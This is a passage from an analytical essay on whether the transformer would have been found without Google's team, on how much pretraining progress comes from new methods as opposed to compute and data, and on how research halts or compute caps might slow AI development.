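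Llion Jones, another co-inventor, recalled at an NVIDIA event that the team started removing pieces of the model to see how much worse it would get, and it got better. Uszkoreit told a16z that there was no single moment of inspiration and that the result needed a series of contributions, including a fast software library and improvements to the training procedure.

The inventors' recollections suggest that the transformer was not an obvious idea. Uszkoreit says in the podcast that it took many months before the approach looked like more than a curiosity. Illia Polosukhin, who built the first versions with Ashish Vaswani, was about to leave Google and had nothing to lose by spending his last months on something risky. Uszkoreit thinks this attitude drew in others. According to VentureBeat, Jones told an audience in San Francisco that "we didn't actually have a good idea" at first, but that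 they had time and no pressure from management.

Doubters included Uszkoreit's father Hans, a computational linguist, according to a history of the project in *Wired*. Ellie Pavlick, a computer scientist and linguist at Brown University, recalled in Quanta Magazine (2025) that Uszkoreit, presenting the model at a workshop, stressed how little its design owed to any insight about language, which was unlikely to persuade people who had spent their careers on grammar. Shazeer told Fortune (2024) that the paper came out "to crickets". Interest must have grown quickly, because by the conference in December the crowd around the team's poster was so large that security had to move them out of the hall.

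These memories are good evidence that the transformer wasn't obvious, but weaker evidence about how long anyone else would have taken to invent it. The inventors told most of these stories years later, when the paper was already famous, and may have exaggerated the doubts to make a better story. Doubt also matters less when an idea is cheap to test, and many universities could have afforded the single eight-chip machine that trained the smaller translation model in 12 hours. But outsiders might have given up too early, because a first attempt without the right training schedule could easily have looked like a failure.

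### Branwen against Christiano

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, and Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, debated in 2021 what would have happened without the transformer. Branwen thought language modelling would have stalled, because LSTMs rarely exceeded 100 million parameters and larger ones stopped improving much. OpenAI might have spent $10 million on a recurrent version of GPT-3, seen poor results, and given up on scaling, which would have left other companies with no success to copy. Branwen argued that no alternative was on its way, since nobody had in fact come up with a recurrent network that scaled like a transformer.

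Christiano replied that the record can't show this, because the outcome depends on what other researchers would have done without the transformer. Researchers were already combining attention with LSTMs by 2017, so he asked whether Branwen was imagining that attention never caught on, or that everyone used it for translation without ever trying it within a sentence. Christiano granted that the consequences might be as bad as Branwen thought, but if the scenario is implausible, we learn little from them about the paper's real value.

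Christiano is right about the logic. Once the transformer existed, the people most likely to improve recurrent networks had good reason to stop, so one would expect no better ones to appear between 2017 and 2021 whether or not they were possible. Jones remembers researchers endlessly adjusting recurrent networks for small gains just before the transformer made the work look irrelevant. Branwen's figure of 100 million parameters also needs qualifying. By January 2017, Shazeer and colleagues had trained language models with up to 137 billion parameters around LSTM layers, although nearly all of the parameters were in sparsely used mixture-of-experts layers between them.

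There is also direct evidence that LSTMs improved predictably with scale. In December 2017 a team at the Chinese company Baidu, led by Joel Hestness, trained LSTM language models on increasing amounts of text and found that the loss followed a power law, meaning each doubling of the data reduced it by about the same percentage. They didn't cite the transformer paper. So the pattern that later led companies to invest in ever larger models was visible in recurrent networks, and a team outside Google found it within six months of the transformer's publication. But Baidu's models were tiny by later standards, and the improvement could still have levelled off long before LSTMs reached the size of GPT-3.

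Branwen later proposed a tutorial, *You Could've Invented Transformers*, that would lead a reader to the design by fixing one problem at a time. It starts with counts of short word sequences and replaces them with a small neural network. Convolutions then let the network use more of the surrounding text, and a network called MLP-Mixer connects every position to every other through fixed weights. The last step makes the weights depend on the words, which leads to queries, keys and values. Branwen calls this step the trickiest and says it isn't obvious.

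Branwen's path is openly fictional, and it can't show how soon someone would have followed it. MLP-Mixer dates from 2021, four years after the transformer. However, researchers had already mostly taken the step Branwen finds hardest, by another route. Bahdanau and colleagues were calculating weights from the words in 2014, because translation requires matching words in one language with words in another. Parikh and colleagues applied the same kind of calculation within a sentence in 2016. By early 2017, the remaining step was to rely on this calculation entirely.

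### How soon another group might have found it

Historians and sociologists have long collected cases of people making the same discovery independently. In 1922 William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148, including calculus and the telephone, and argued that inventions become nearly inevitable once the knowledge they need is in place. Robert Merton and Elinor Barber later studied 264 cases, of which 179 had two discoverers, 51 had three and 17 had four. In 1961 Merton argued that even when a discovery had one known discoverer, other scientists had usually been working on it too and stopped when they read that someone else had finished.

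Merton's counts allow a rough estimate of how often a second discoverer exists. In 1963, the historian of science Derek de Solla Price compared discoveries to 1,000 apples and researchers to 1,000 blindfolded people who each reach for one. By chance alone, two people would reach for the same apple in about 184 cases, three in 61 and four in 15, close to Merton's counts of 179, 51 and 17. In the same model, at least one person reaches for 632 of the apples, and two or more people reach for 264 of those. So if the first person to reach for an apple had stayed home, someone else would have taken it in 264 of 632 cases, or 42%.

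That number is fragile. Nobody has counted the discoveries with a single discoverer, so the fit tests only part of the model, and it leaves out people who gave up when they read the news. In the other direction, the lists use a loose standard for what counts as the same discovery. The economist Jacob Schmookler complained that Ogburn and Thomas had grouped together inventions that shared little more than a general purpose. If the invention is loosely defined as "a translator without recurrence", Facebook found it a month before Google, but if the definition requires self-attention throughout, Google was alone.

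More recent work tries to avoid hand-picked lists. Michaël Bikard, a management scholar, looks for "idea twins" by searching for papers that later researchers regularly cite side by side in the same bracket. This gives him a much more systematic sample, which he uses to compare what happens to the same idea in different places. But the method finds only ideas that have a twin, so it can't show what share of all ideas have one.

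Machine learning researchers do sometimes invent the same thing independently at about the same time. The self-attention mechanism of Lin and colleagues is one example. Another is the variational autoencoder, a widely used method for generating images and other data, which Diederik Kingma and Max Welling published in December 2013 and a DeepMind team published independently less than a month later. The best candidate for an independent invention of the transformer is DiSAN, a network that researchers in Sydney and Seattle released in September 2017. It processes sentences with self-attention and without recurrence or convolution. Its inventors cite the Google paper, which came out in June, so they may have taken the idea from it. But three months is a short time to start and finish such a project, so some of the work was probably under way before June.

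The case for an early rediscovery rests mostly on the number of groups that were trying to get rid of recurrence. A second team at Google was trying to do it with convolutions, and Facebook had just succeeded. In November 2016, a team at the software company Salesforce had published a partly recurrent, partly convolutional network that ran up to 16 times faster than an LSTM. All of these teams wanted to stop their chips from standing idle, and this reason grew stronger with each generation of chips. One of them would probably have tried attention within the sentence before long, though it might have taken them longer to find that attention worked better with everything else removed. When Uszkoreit (2017) announced the design to a wider public in *Transformer* in August 2017, he still described recurrent networks as the core of the leading approaches to language.

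### Whether another design could have replaced it

Even if nobody had found the transformer, something else might have made large language models practical. Jones now leans towards this view. In a talk in January 2026, summarised in Stellar Moments' *Closing the Intelligence Gap* (2026), he called the transformer an engineering breakthrough rather than an architectural one. Its components already existed, and the team arranged them to push as much data through the hardware as possible. Jones added that most researchers would agree recurrent networks would work just as well if they could scale as effectively. Shazeer drew an analogy with steam engines at the NVIDIA event. He thought an industrial revolution that ran on steam alone would have been possible, but "it would just have been a pain".

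MLP-Mixer, Google's 2021 rival to the transformer, keeps the transformer's general layout but mixes information between positions with fixed weights. It came close to transformers at recognising images, but it needs inputs of a fixed size, which makes it poorly suited to writing text.

Mamba, which Albert Gu and Tri Dao released in December 2023, is a more serious rival. It returns to a state that changes with each token, but in a form that chips can process in parallel. Suppose that each step only multiplies the old state by a number and adds another number:

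*hₜ = aₜhₜ₋₁ + bₜ*

Two steps in a row then have the same form as one, because *hₜ = (aₜaₜ₋₁)hₜ₋₂ + (aₜbₜ₋₁ + bₜ)*. A chip can merge all the steps in pairs, then merge the pairs, and so on, so 1,024 tokens take about 10 rounds instead of 1,024 steps. An LSTM doesn't allow this shortcut, because its state passes through a more complicated function at every step. Gu and Dao reported that a Mamba model with 3 billion parameters matched transformers twice its size.

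In 2024, Sepp Hochreiter, one of the two inventors of the LSTM, and his colleagues introduced an updated LSTM called xLSTM. They gave the network a much larger memory and, in one version, removed the dependence between steps that had prevented parallel training. At sizes up to about a billion parameters, xLSTM performed as well as transformers or slightly better.

At a larger scale the results were more mixed. Researchers at Nvidia, led by Roger Waleffe, trained transformers and Mamba models with 8 billion parameters on the same data, up to 3.5 trillion tokens. The pure Mamba models equalled or beat the transformer on many tasks but did worse when they had to copy text exactly or learn from examples in the prompt. Mamba has to fit what it has read into a fixed-size state, so it can lose details that a transformer can look up in the original text. A hybrid with a few attention layers beat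 the transformer on all 12 standard tasks. Some companies have since adopted such hybrids. In Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, for example, three quarters of the layers that pass information between words are recurrent and the rest use attention.

So a language model can come close to the frontier with very little self-attention, though the best designs still have some. The usual reply is that the rival designs came after the transformer and drew on work done with it. Hochreiter's team built xLSTM to see how far LSTMs could go with the latest techniques from modern language models, and it stores information as keys and values. Mamba's developers trained it with a recipe that others had refined on transformers. Uszkoreit himself co-invented MLP-Mixer. And everyone who worked on these networks after 2020 knew that a very large language model was worth building, which nobody could have known from LSTMs.

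The reply has some force, but much of what the rivals borrowed didn't originate with the transformer. The Adam training procedure dates from 2014, shortcuts around layers from 2015 and layer normalisation from 2016. Pretraining a language model and then adapting it to other tasks had its first big successes in early 2018 with two LSTM systems, ULMFiT and ELMo. The trick of merging recurrent steps was also available by September 2017, when Eric Martin and Chris Cundy applied it to recurrent networks, though hardly anyone followed it up for years. Without the transformer, their paper would probably have had more readers. A design like Mamba might then have appeared well before 2023, but perhaps in a cruder form and with less money behind it.

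### How much delay each side's premises imply

Neither Branwen nor Christiano gave a number of years, but we can approximate their positions with simple assumptions. If several groups are independently looking for the same idea, their rates of success add up, and the average wait is one divided by the total rate. Suppose three groups each had an even chance of finding the transformer within a year. An even chance corresponds to a rate of ln 2, or 0.69 a year, so the three together have a rate of 2.08 and the average wait is a little under six months. With two groups that each have a one-in-four chance per year, the average wait is 1.7 years. Someone who thinks, like Christiano, that attention was already popular and self-attention was an unsurprising next step should therefore expect a delay of between half a year and two years.

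Branwen's premises lead to much longer delays. If one group has a one-in-ten chance of success each year, the average wait is nine and a half years. Dating a replacement from Mamba instead gives a delay of six and a half years after the transformer. That figure could be too high, because the transformer drew people away from recurrent networks, or too low, because Mamba benefited from experience with transformers. Models small enough for an LSTM would have arrived on time, and the delay would have affected only those beyond the point where LSTMs stall.

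If LSTMs don't stall, AI would reach the same capabilities even without the transformer, once growing compute budgets made up for the efficiency gap that Gundlach and colleagues measured.

The evidence is closer to Christiano's premises. Teams at several companies had the same motive and most of the same parts, and at least one alternative was technically feasible. A delay of one or two years seems more likely than one of five or more. The main reason for doubt is that the right combination looked unpromising for months, even to the people building it.

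The type of halt would also have mattered. All eight inventors worked at Google, one while a student at the University of Toronto, so a public-funding halt in 2016 would barely have affected the project. An earlier one might have hurt more, because attention for translation came from Bengio's university laboratory in Montreal. Under a publication halt, Google wouldn't have read that work. But in the same month of 2014 that the Montreal work appeared, Google's own translation researchers were struggling with long sentences and had begun feeding them in backwards to get better results, so they had good reason to look for a better solution themselves.

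The transformer alone can't show how often other teams would rediscover an idea. Even if someone could rerun history and saw another team find the transformer within a year, the 95% confidence interval for the share of ideas rediscovered that quickly would run from 2.5% to 100%. The transformer is also an unusual case, which people discuss because its effect was so large. Most improvements in AI are smaller and probably easier to rediscover.

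The field has also changed since 2017. Jones now tells researchers who do standard AI work to assume that three or four other groups are doing very similar or identical work. In that case, losing any one group's paper would matter little. But he also thinks that money and competition have narrowed research to variations on the transformer. If so, a halt today would delay the next small improvement by less than it would have in 2017, but might delay a fundamentally different architecture by more.

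## Experiments on how much ideas and compute each contribute

The history of the transformer suggests how soon someone else might have found it, but not how much progress would have been lost in the meantime. To estimate that loss, researchers have to separate the gains due to better methods from those due to more compute, which is hard because developers have nearly always improved their methods and added compute at the same time.

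### The 22,000-fold estimate

The best-known attempt is statistical. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, collected results for 231 models from 2012 to 2023, measured on the same few collections of text. They started from a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's loss from its size and the amount of text it trains on:

loss = *A*/*N*ᵅ + *B*/*D*ᵝ

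Here *N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of tokens, and the other letters are constants estimated from the data. To represent improvements in methods, Ho and colleagues let each parameter and token count for more every year, at a constant rate of growth. They then looked for the rates that best fitted the results.

By this estimate, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. From 2014 to 2023 (later papers usually give the start as 2012), the gains were equivalent to using 22,000 times more compute. Training compute grew about a millionfold over the same period, so compute contributed more even on this estimate.

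Ho and colleagues never observed a gain of even 10,000 in their data. The larger figure comes from extending a yearly rate over nine years. It also assumes that all developers in a given year have equally good methods and that a method is worth the same at every scale, both of which are doubtful.

Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, challenges the first assumption. Developers decide how much data to use after seeing how good their methods are. If those with weaker methods compensate by using more data, data will look less useful than it is, and the statistical fit will attribute the missing benefit to the passage of time. There is some evidence of this, since the exponent *β* is around 0.37 in experiments that keep the method fixed but 0.04 in Ho and colleagues' fit. Their estimated rate of progress is inversely proportional to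 *β*, so it could be nine times too high. A growth rate nine times lower would reduce 22,000 to about 3.

Whitfill calls this a first pass, and Ho and colleagues explain the low exponent differently, by the range of model sizes in their data. The bias could also go the other way. In Whitfill's simulations, the true rate of progress was 45% a year. The statistical estimate was 93% when developers with better methods tended to use less data, and 16.5% when they tended to use more. Whitfill therefore recommends experiments, in which researchers choose the methods and the compute themselves.

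### Taking a transformer apart

Gundlach and colleagues ran such experiments on the main changes between 2012 and 2023. They began with ablations, in which researchers remove or replace one part of a system and measure how much worse it performs. They trained a transformer of 3.6 million parameters with modern parts, then replaced one part at a time with an older version. For each variant of the model, they retuned the learning rate, which controls the size of the training steps, and recorded how much compute it took to reach a loss of 5.3.

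| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
| --- | --- |
| Rescaling the numbers before each layer's calculation instead of after it | 1.87 |
| AdamW, a version of Adam, instead of plain gradient descent | 1.67 |
| Rotary position encoding instead of the original kind | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU instead of an older activation function | 1.17 |
| Newer schedules for the learning rate | under 1.05 |

None of these gains reaches a factor of two, and their combined effect is smaller than their product. Gundlach and colleagues separately estimated the gain from each of the four changes other than the optimizer, including 9% from a simpler way of rescaling. Multiplied together, these estimates predict a 3.55-fold gain. But when the team reversed all four changes at once, the old-style transformer needed only 1.33 times as much compute as the modern one. They suspect that components work better with others from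 the same period, so an old component does more harm in a modern model than it did in an older one.

The same thing happened when they compared the modern transformer with an LSTM. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold advantage, but the measured advantage was 7.9-fold. They then multiplied the measured figure by published estimates for three things they couldn't easily test at this size: 2 for mixture of experts, 3 for better datasets and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens. The total is 76-fold, still almost 300 times too small to explain Ho and colleagues' figure.

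### Gains that grow with compute

To look for the missing gains, Gundlach and colleagues trained both designs at many sizes, from 1.6 million parameters up to 29 million for the transformer and 20.5 million for the LSTM. They subtracted 1.9, about the lowest loss any model can reach because text is never fully predictable, from every result. Each doubling of compute cut the remaining loss by 6.2% for the transformer and 4.5% for the LSTM.

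This small difference compounds. Each time the transformer's compute grows tenfold, the LSTM's must grow about 24-fold to keep up, so the gap widens by a factor of 2.4. That is why the transformer's advantage could be a factor of 7.9 at one level of loss and 29 at a lower one. Based on the fitted curves, it was about 77 at the compute levels of 2017. The old-style transformer, by contrast, improved almost as fast with added compute as the modern one. The changes in the table therefore gave a modest, roughly constant benefit, while the transformer was a scale-dependent innovation, whose benefit grew with the size of the training run.

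The second scale-dependent innovation corrected a rule for dividing extra compute between a bigger model and more text. A team led by Jared Kaplan, then working with OpenAI, published the rule in 2020. Under it, a developer with ten times the compute makes the model 5.4 times larger and gives it 1.9 times as much text. DeepMind's Chinchilla project found in 2022 that both should grow about equally, by a factor of 3.2 each. The mistake wasted little compute in small models, but it wasted more as training runs grew.

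Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the typical compute of notable models in 2023. At that scale, switching from the LSTM to the transformer gives a 352-fold gain, the Chinchilla correction a 3.7-fold gain, and everything else a 2.6-fold gain. The combined gain is about 3,360-fold, within a factor of seven of Ho and colleagues' 22,000. On a logarithmic scale, the transformer accounts for 72% of the total and Chinchilla for 16%.

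Measured progress in methods can therefore continue without any discoveries. If developers had adopted one improved transformer and then only made it bigger, their efficiency would have risen by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM, because compute was growing, but not at all relative to an ordinary transformer. A statistical model that assumes a method gives the same efficiency gain at every scale may count the rise relative to the LSTM as a series of new ideas.

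### How far to trust the extrapolation

The whole study took three days on eight older chips, and applying its results from models of under 30 million parameters to the scale of 2023 requires a long extrapolation. Anson Ho, who led the earlier estimate, accepts that scale-dependence probably explains much of the measured progress. But Ho, writing for Epoch AI, objects that the extrapolation spans about five orders of magnitude of compute and that scale-dependence might itself change with scale.

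The total of 3,360 is sensitive to the measured difference between the two slopes. If the true difference is 25% smaller or larger, the total becomes 485 or 35,860, and the higher of these exceeds Ho and colleagues' own figure. The transformer and Chinchilla still account for most of the gain in both cases, so that finding is more reliable than the total.

The comparison could overstate or understate how quickly LSTMs fall behind transformers as compute grows. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and hardly any time on LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might fall behind more slowly. On the other hand, every model in the study processed only 128 tokens at a time, about a paragraph, and an LSTM's poor memory matters less in short texts. Gundlach and colleagues also assumed that a mixture of experts gives a constant twofold gain. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of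 Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies that found gains of 7 and 20 times at large scales, still growing with compute, which would make mixture of experts a third scale-dependent innovation.

The choice of LSTM matters most for estimating the effect of a halt. Gundlach and colleagues used a design that was available in 2012 and left out much stronger later versions such as xLSTM. The figure of 352 therefore describes how much better the transformer is than an old LSTM. Never having had the transformer would have set progress back by less than that, because researchers would have kept improving the alternatives.

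The study also covers only pretraining methods known by 2023, so it leaves out reinforcement learning and whatever caused the recent steep fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss.

### The Chicago tests

In *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), Sanderson, Foley and colleagues at the University of Chicago had already looked for the same pattern. They trained small versions of GPT-2 in two sizes, adding one method at a time, and measured the savings in training steps as a ratio. A value below 1 means the method made training less efficient.

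| Method | Gain at about 50 million parameters | Gain at about 110 million |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Layer normalization | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position encoding | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| All three together | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention, which saves memory | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention, which skips some comparisons between words | 0.52 | 0.96 |

In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson (2025) reported that his team got a 3.5-fold gain from the three "compute-independent" methods, compared with 10- to 50-fold from the transformer. He gives the size of the test model as about 165 million parameters, but the team's paper reports the 3.5-fold gain for its smaller model and only a 1.8-fold gain for the larger one. So these methods may depend on compute. If their benefit halves when the model doubles in size, they would do little for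 frontier models. But the team couldn't afford large experiments and stopped each run after about a twelfth of the usual training, so the short runs could also explain the drop.

Both attention methods badly hurt the small model but barely harmed the larger one. A laboratory that tested them only at the smaller size would have rejected them.

Sanderson and colleagues calculated the figure for the transformer, a range of 20 to 50, from the translation results in the original transformer paper, not from these tests. The top of that range comes from comparing one transformer with an ensemble of several convolutional models, which uses a lot of compute to get a good score. Still, the range overlaps with what Gundlach and colleagues measured by a different method, and both teams found that one change of architecture contributed more than all the small refinements combined.

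### How much compute it takes to find a method

If the best methods show their benefits only at large scale, a compute cap that also covered experiments might stop researchers from finding them. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examines how much compute past discoveries needed. Barnett, who works at MIRI, listed 36 pretraining methods used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each method, he added up the compute for all the experiments in the paper that introduced it.

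Some of the 36 innovations took little compute to develop. The experiments for the transformer took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, less than a ten-millionth of the compute that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4. Nine needed almost no computation because they do the same mathematics faster, so researchers only have to check the speed. Some of those nine did need a lot of hardware for a short time. The tests of ZeRO, a way of spreading a model over many chips, used hardware about 600 times as powerful as the transformer experiments did.

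Barnett then found that about half of the 36 methods would still have been possible if no project had been allowed more compute than GPT-2's training run, or more than eight of Nvidia's H100 chips. Barnett concludes that a compute cap alone is unlikely to slow the search for better methods dramatically.

This count understates the obstacle in some ways. It leaves out failed experiments, later tests at full scale, and the secret methods of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It also gives a minor refinement the same weight as the transformer. The Chinchilla correction, for instance, took a series of very large training runs to find, so a strict cap would probably have blocked it. However, researchers under a cap would have run smaller experiments and stopped the hopeless ones earlier, so they might still have found some of the excluded half.

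The compute used to develop new methods has also been growing by a factor of about 2.5 a year. If that trend continues, the typical new method in 2028 will take about 10²⁴ FLOP and 1,000 H100s to develop. A compute cap set at the level of GPT-2 would then exclude far more than half of new methods.

Tom Davidson, who helped define the compute-equivalent gain, doubts that researchers need frontier-scale experiments. According to Josephson, Davidson argues that they can extrapolate from small runs, and that progress in methods hasn't slowed even though fewer experiments now come close to the size of the largest models. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading company may now use hundreds of H100s, more than most universities have. If so, a cap on experiment size might allow university experiments and still stop the kind of test that companies rely on.

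### What remains after the transformer

Both sets of experiments are hard to reconcile with the steady flow of inventions that an eight-month halving time seems to imply. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes tries to work out what else has made models better. He attributes a huge gain to the transformer with properly chosen settings. He estimates that all other improvements to the core learning method since 2018 add perhaps a factor of 10, or about 30% a year. This includes a factor of 2 or 3 for mixture of experts, at most 1.5 for the refinements that Gundlach and colleagues tested, and a guess of 2 for everything they didn't test.

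Byrnes attributes much of the remaining progress to data and engineering. Companies pay experts to write training material and use strong models to generate text for weaker ones. Engineers adapt the software to each new generation of chips, which takes a lot of work but can't produce exponential gains, since no chip can run at more than 100% of its capacity. Byrnes puts methods for handling long texts in a category of their own and doesn't estimate their value. Reinforcement learning goes in another category, for changes that can't really be described as savings in compute.

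As a check, Byrnes uses nanochat, a small open model by OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy. It matches GPT-2 on a set of knowledge and reasoning tasks and costs about $73 to train, while GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019. Byrnes suggests that this saving of about 600-fold in seven years could come from multiplying the gains from cheaper hardware (6x), better methods (5x), better engineering (2.5x) and better data (8x).

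Byrnes chose these four numbers to multiply to exactly 600, so they show only that the account is possible. The total is more informative. Without the cheaper hardware, the saving is about 100-fold, whereas a halving every eight months would have produced a saving of about 1,450-fold. Even with better data included, progress at the scale of GPT-2 has therefore been much slower than the headline rate.

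A later experiment came close to Byrnes's guesses. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, took one published model design and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained small models with different combinations of the two. They compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newest text improved results as much as 12 times the compute would, and the newest design as much as 3.7 times. Using both was equivalent to about 15 times the compute, well below the 44 times expected from multiplying the separate gains, so here too the gains overlapped.

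Better data may matter less at the frontier. Patel and Han point out that a small model has little capacity and benefits from carefully chosen text, while a large one can absorb almost anything. They also used only public text, mostly different selections from the same crawl of the web, so the experiment doesn't measure the effect of the human-written and artificial data that companies buy or make. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge, whose argument Byrnes and Ho both cite, sees signs that methods have recently begun to contribute more. Millidge's examples include DeepSeek's more compact form of attention and the Muon optimizer.

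One reader of Byrnes's essay objected that engineering can't have added much, because large training runs have used between 30% and 55% of their chips' capacity ever since 2019. Byrnes accepted the figures but replied that bigger clusters waste more time on communication, so engineers have to keep improving the software just to keep that share from falling. If a full research halt stopped this work too, developers would get less out of each new generation of hardware.

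The same reader listed 15 methods in DeepSeek's and Moonshot AI's models that Gundlach and colleagues had not tested. A co-author replied that the study covers only the years up to 2023 and deliberately leaves such methods out. Another reader thought that reinforcement learning should count as a gain in efficiency, because a small model trained with it can match a much larger one trained without it. On that view, the estimate of a 10-fold gain since 2018 is far too low.

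One reader's objection concerned Gopher, a DeepMind model from 2021. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, Gopher matched two open model families from 2023 with about a tenth of the compute, even though DeepMind had trained it under Kaplan's inefficient scaling rule. The reader could find no published method that explained this. Byrnes suspects that the difference came from the data, since DeepMind had about 20 times as much text from books. The comparison covers only one benchmark, and neither open family was meant to set records. But if two more years of published research couldn't make up for DeepMind's private advantages, access to papers was probably not the main limit on the open models.

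### Living off old ideas

Gundlach and colleagues' figures allow a rough estimate of how far a past halt would have set developers back. Suppose everyone had stopped looking for better pretraining methods just after the transformer appeared. By 2023 developers would still have had the transformer's 352-fold advantage over the LSTM, because most of that advantage came from using more compute. They would have missed the Chinchilla correction and the small refinements, which together multiplied efficiency by about 10. If later discoveries also explain the whole gap between 3,360 and 22,000, the missed gain rises to about 60-fold. At the usual growth in training compute, developers would have made up a tenfold loss in under two years and a 60-fold loss in about three.

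A publication halt would have slowed progress less than that, since companies could have kept looking for better methods in private. This is the main reason to expect such a halt to do little while compute keeps growing. Forethought also expects little from plans that would hold back methods but let training runs grow.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives an extreme version of this dependence in one formula:

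*C* = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

*C* is capability, *A* is the quality of methods and *T* is training compute. Methods help only as far as there is enough compute to use them. If *A* is 1,000 and *T* is 100, capability is 100 × 100 = 10,000. If research then stops and compute grows tenfold, capability rises to a million, the same as if research had continued. The halt matters only once compute passes 1,000, when better methods would be needed to make full use of it. If compute instead stays at 100, capability stays at 10,000 however good the methods get.

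Nobody has shown that AI is this extreme, and two of the findings above suggest it isn't. Better data raised performance at fixed compute in Patel and Han's experiment, so a compute cap would leave some room for progress. They also believe newer model designs were valuable mainly because they made big training runs possible. As models grow, training becomes unstable and chips run out of memory, and researchers have repeatedly had to work around these problems. The benefits of such fixes hardly show up in small experiments. But without them, developers might not be able to keep scaling up an old method, in which case a full research halt would slow progress more than the rough estimate suggests.

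Scale-dependence also affects how long a compute cap would remain effective. One proposed international agreement would limit training runs to 10²⁴ FLOP and also ban research, because better methods would otherwise increase the effective compute available under the limit by a factor of 3 a year. Forethought argues that this rate is too high if compute stops growing. Using figures from an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' study, it compares a 21,400-fold efficiency gain from 2017 to 2025 with compute growing as it actually did to a 155-fold gain at a constant 10¹⁸ FLOP, almost all of it from the transformer. This weakens the case for adding a research ban to a strict cap, although better data could still make the cap less effective.

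### Stopping the next rare idea

The same experiments also support the view that a halt could slow frontier models. If one idea produced 72% of the logarithmic gain over a decade, most papers hardly matter, but a halt that prevented an idea as important as the transformer could slow progress a great deal. A count of papers or a yearly average wouldn't show this effect. The halt would seem to do nothing for years, and the loss from the missing idea would then grow with every increase in compute.

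How long such an idea would stay hidden depends on whether research and compute growth continue. Forethought argues that growing compute makes scale-dependent innovations easier to notice. If nobody had yet invented the transformer, even a badly built one might beat an LSTM by a factor of 100 at 2026 compute levels, and a researcher would need little skill to see that it worked. Under a publication halt, companies with large clusters would probably find the next big idea before long. This argument fails under a full research halt, because nobody would be trying new designs. It is also weaker under a compute cap. Gundlach and colleagues warn that such ideas can look unremarkable in small experiments, as the attention methods did in the Chicago tests. But the transformer itself was already about eight times as efficient as an LSTM in their smallest comparisons, so a cap might not have hidden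 it.

A discovery delayed by a halt would also give a larger gain when it arrived, because training runs would be bigger by then. A method that gives a threefold gain today might give a much larger one in a few years, and developers would get all of it at once. The halt would delay models released before the discovery, but later models might arrive almost on schedule.

Under a publication halt, a company that discovered a scale-dependent innovation could keep it secret. Developers with the most compute already gain the most from such innovations, and if one of them kept one secret, its lead would grow with each larger model it trained.

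## Growth models and expert estimates of cutting research inputs

Experiments can't show how many methods would have gone undiscovered with fewer people, less money or less compute, because they measure how much a method helps only after somebody has found it. Estimates of that come from economic models, which relate research inputs to discoveries, and from surveys of AI researchers. The two sets of estimates differ by a factor of ten or more.

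### From compute to ideas to capability

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses a short model to estimate how long progress in AI agents would be delayed if compute grew more slowly. It measures an agent's capability by its time horizon, which is the time a skilled person would need for software tasks that the agent completes half the time. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

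They start from the assumption that the time horizon *Y* depends only on effective compute, meaning training compute *C* multiplied by the quality of methods *A*:

*Y* = *F*(*A* × *C*)

The second equation covers the search for better methods. The economist Charles Jones proposed it in 1995 for research in general:

yearly improvement in *A* = *k* × *A*^(1−β) × *E*^λ

Here *E* is experimental compute and *k* is a constant. The exponent λ sets how much faster methods improve when developers run more experiments, and β sets how much harder each further percentage gain becomes as methods get better. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate of *A*, which is *k* × *E*^λ / *A*^β. If both exponents are 1, methods that are twice as good improve at half the percentage rate, unless developers also double their experimental compute.

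Growth under this equation corrects itself. If methods improve too fast for the available compute, the denominator outgrows the numerator and progress slows. If they improve too slowly, progress speeds up. Whitfill and colleagues calculate that this adjustment takes only months when compute grows as fast as it does now. The growth rates (on a logarithmic scale) then settle into a fixed proportion:

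growth of *A* = (λ/β) × growth of *E*

Suppose, finally, that each 1% increase in effective compute raises the time horizon by γ%, and that training and experimental compute grow at the same rate. Then:

growth of *Y* = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

Compute contributes in two ways here, by making training runs bigger and by running the experiments that improve the methods. Halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the time horizon. Whitfill and colleagues use estimates of 0.454 for γ and 0.95 for λ/β. With these values and compute growing 4.1-fold a year, the time horizon would double every 6.7 months, close to what METR observed.

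### How well the model holds up

If γ is constant, then within a family of models trained by the same methods at different sizes, the time horizon plotted against compute on logarithmic axes should form a straight line, and different families should have the same slope. Whitfill and colleagues tested this with Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, using 30 data points across about four orders of magnitude of compute. A single slope explained 91% of the variation, and 95% after they corrected for Meta having trained its small and large models on the same amount of text.

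They call this consistent with the theory but not decisive, which seems right, because the lines flatten somewhat at the top and most time horizons are inferred from other benchmarks. More importantly for a halt, the test covers only the link from effective compute to capability, not the second equation, which determines what happens when research inputs fall.

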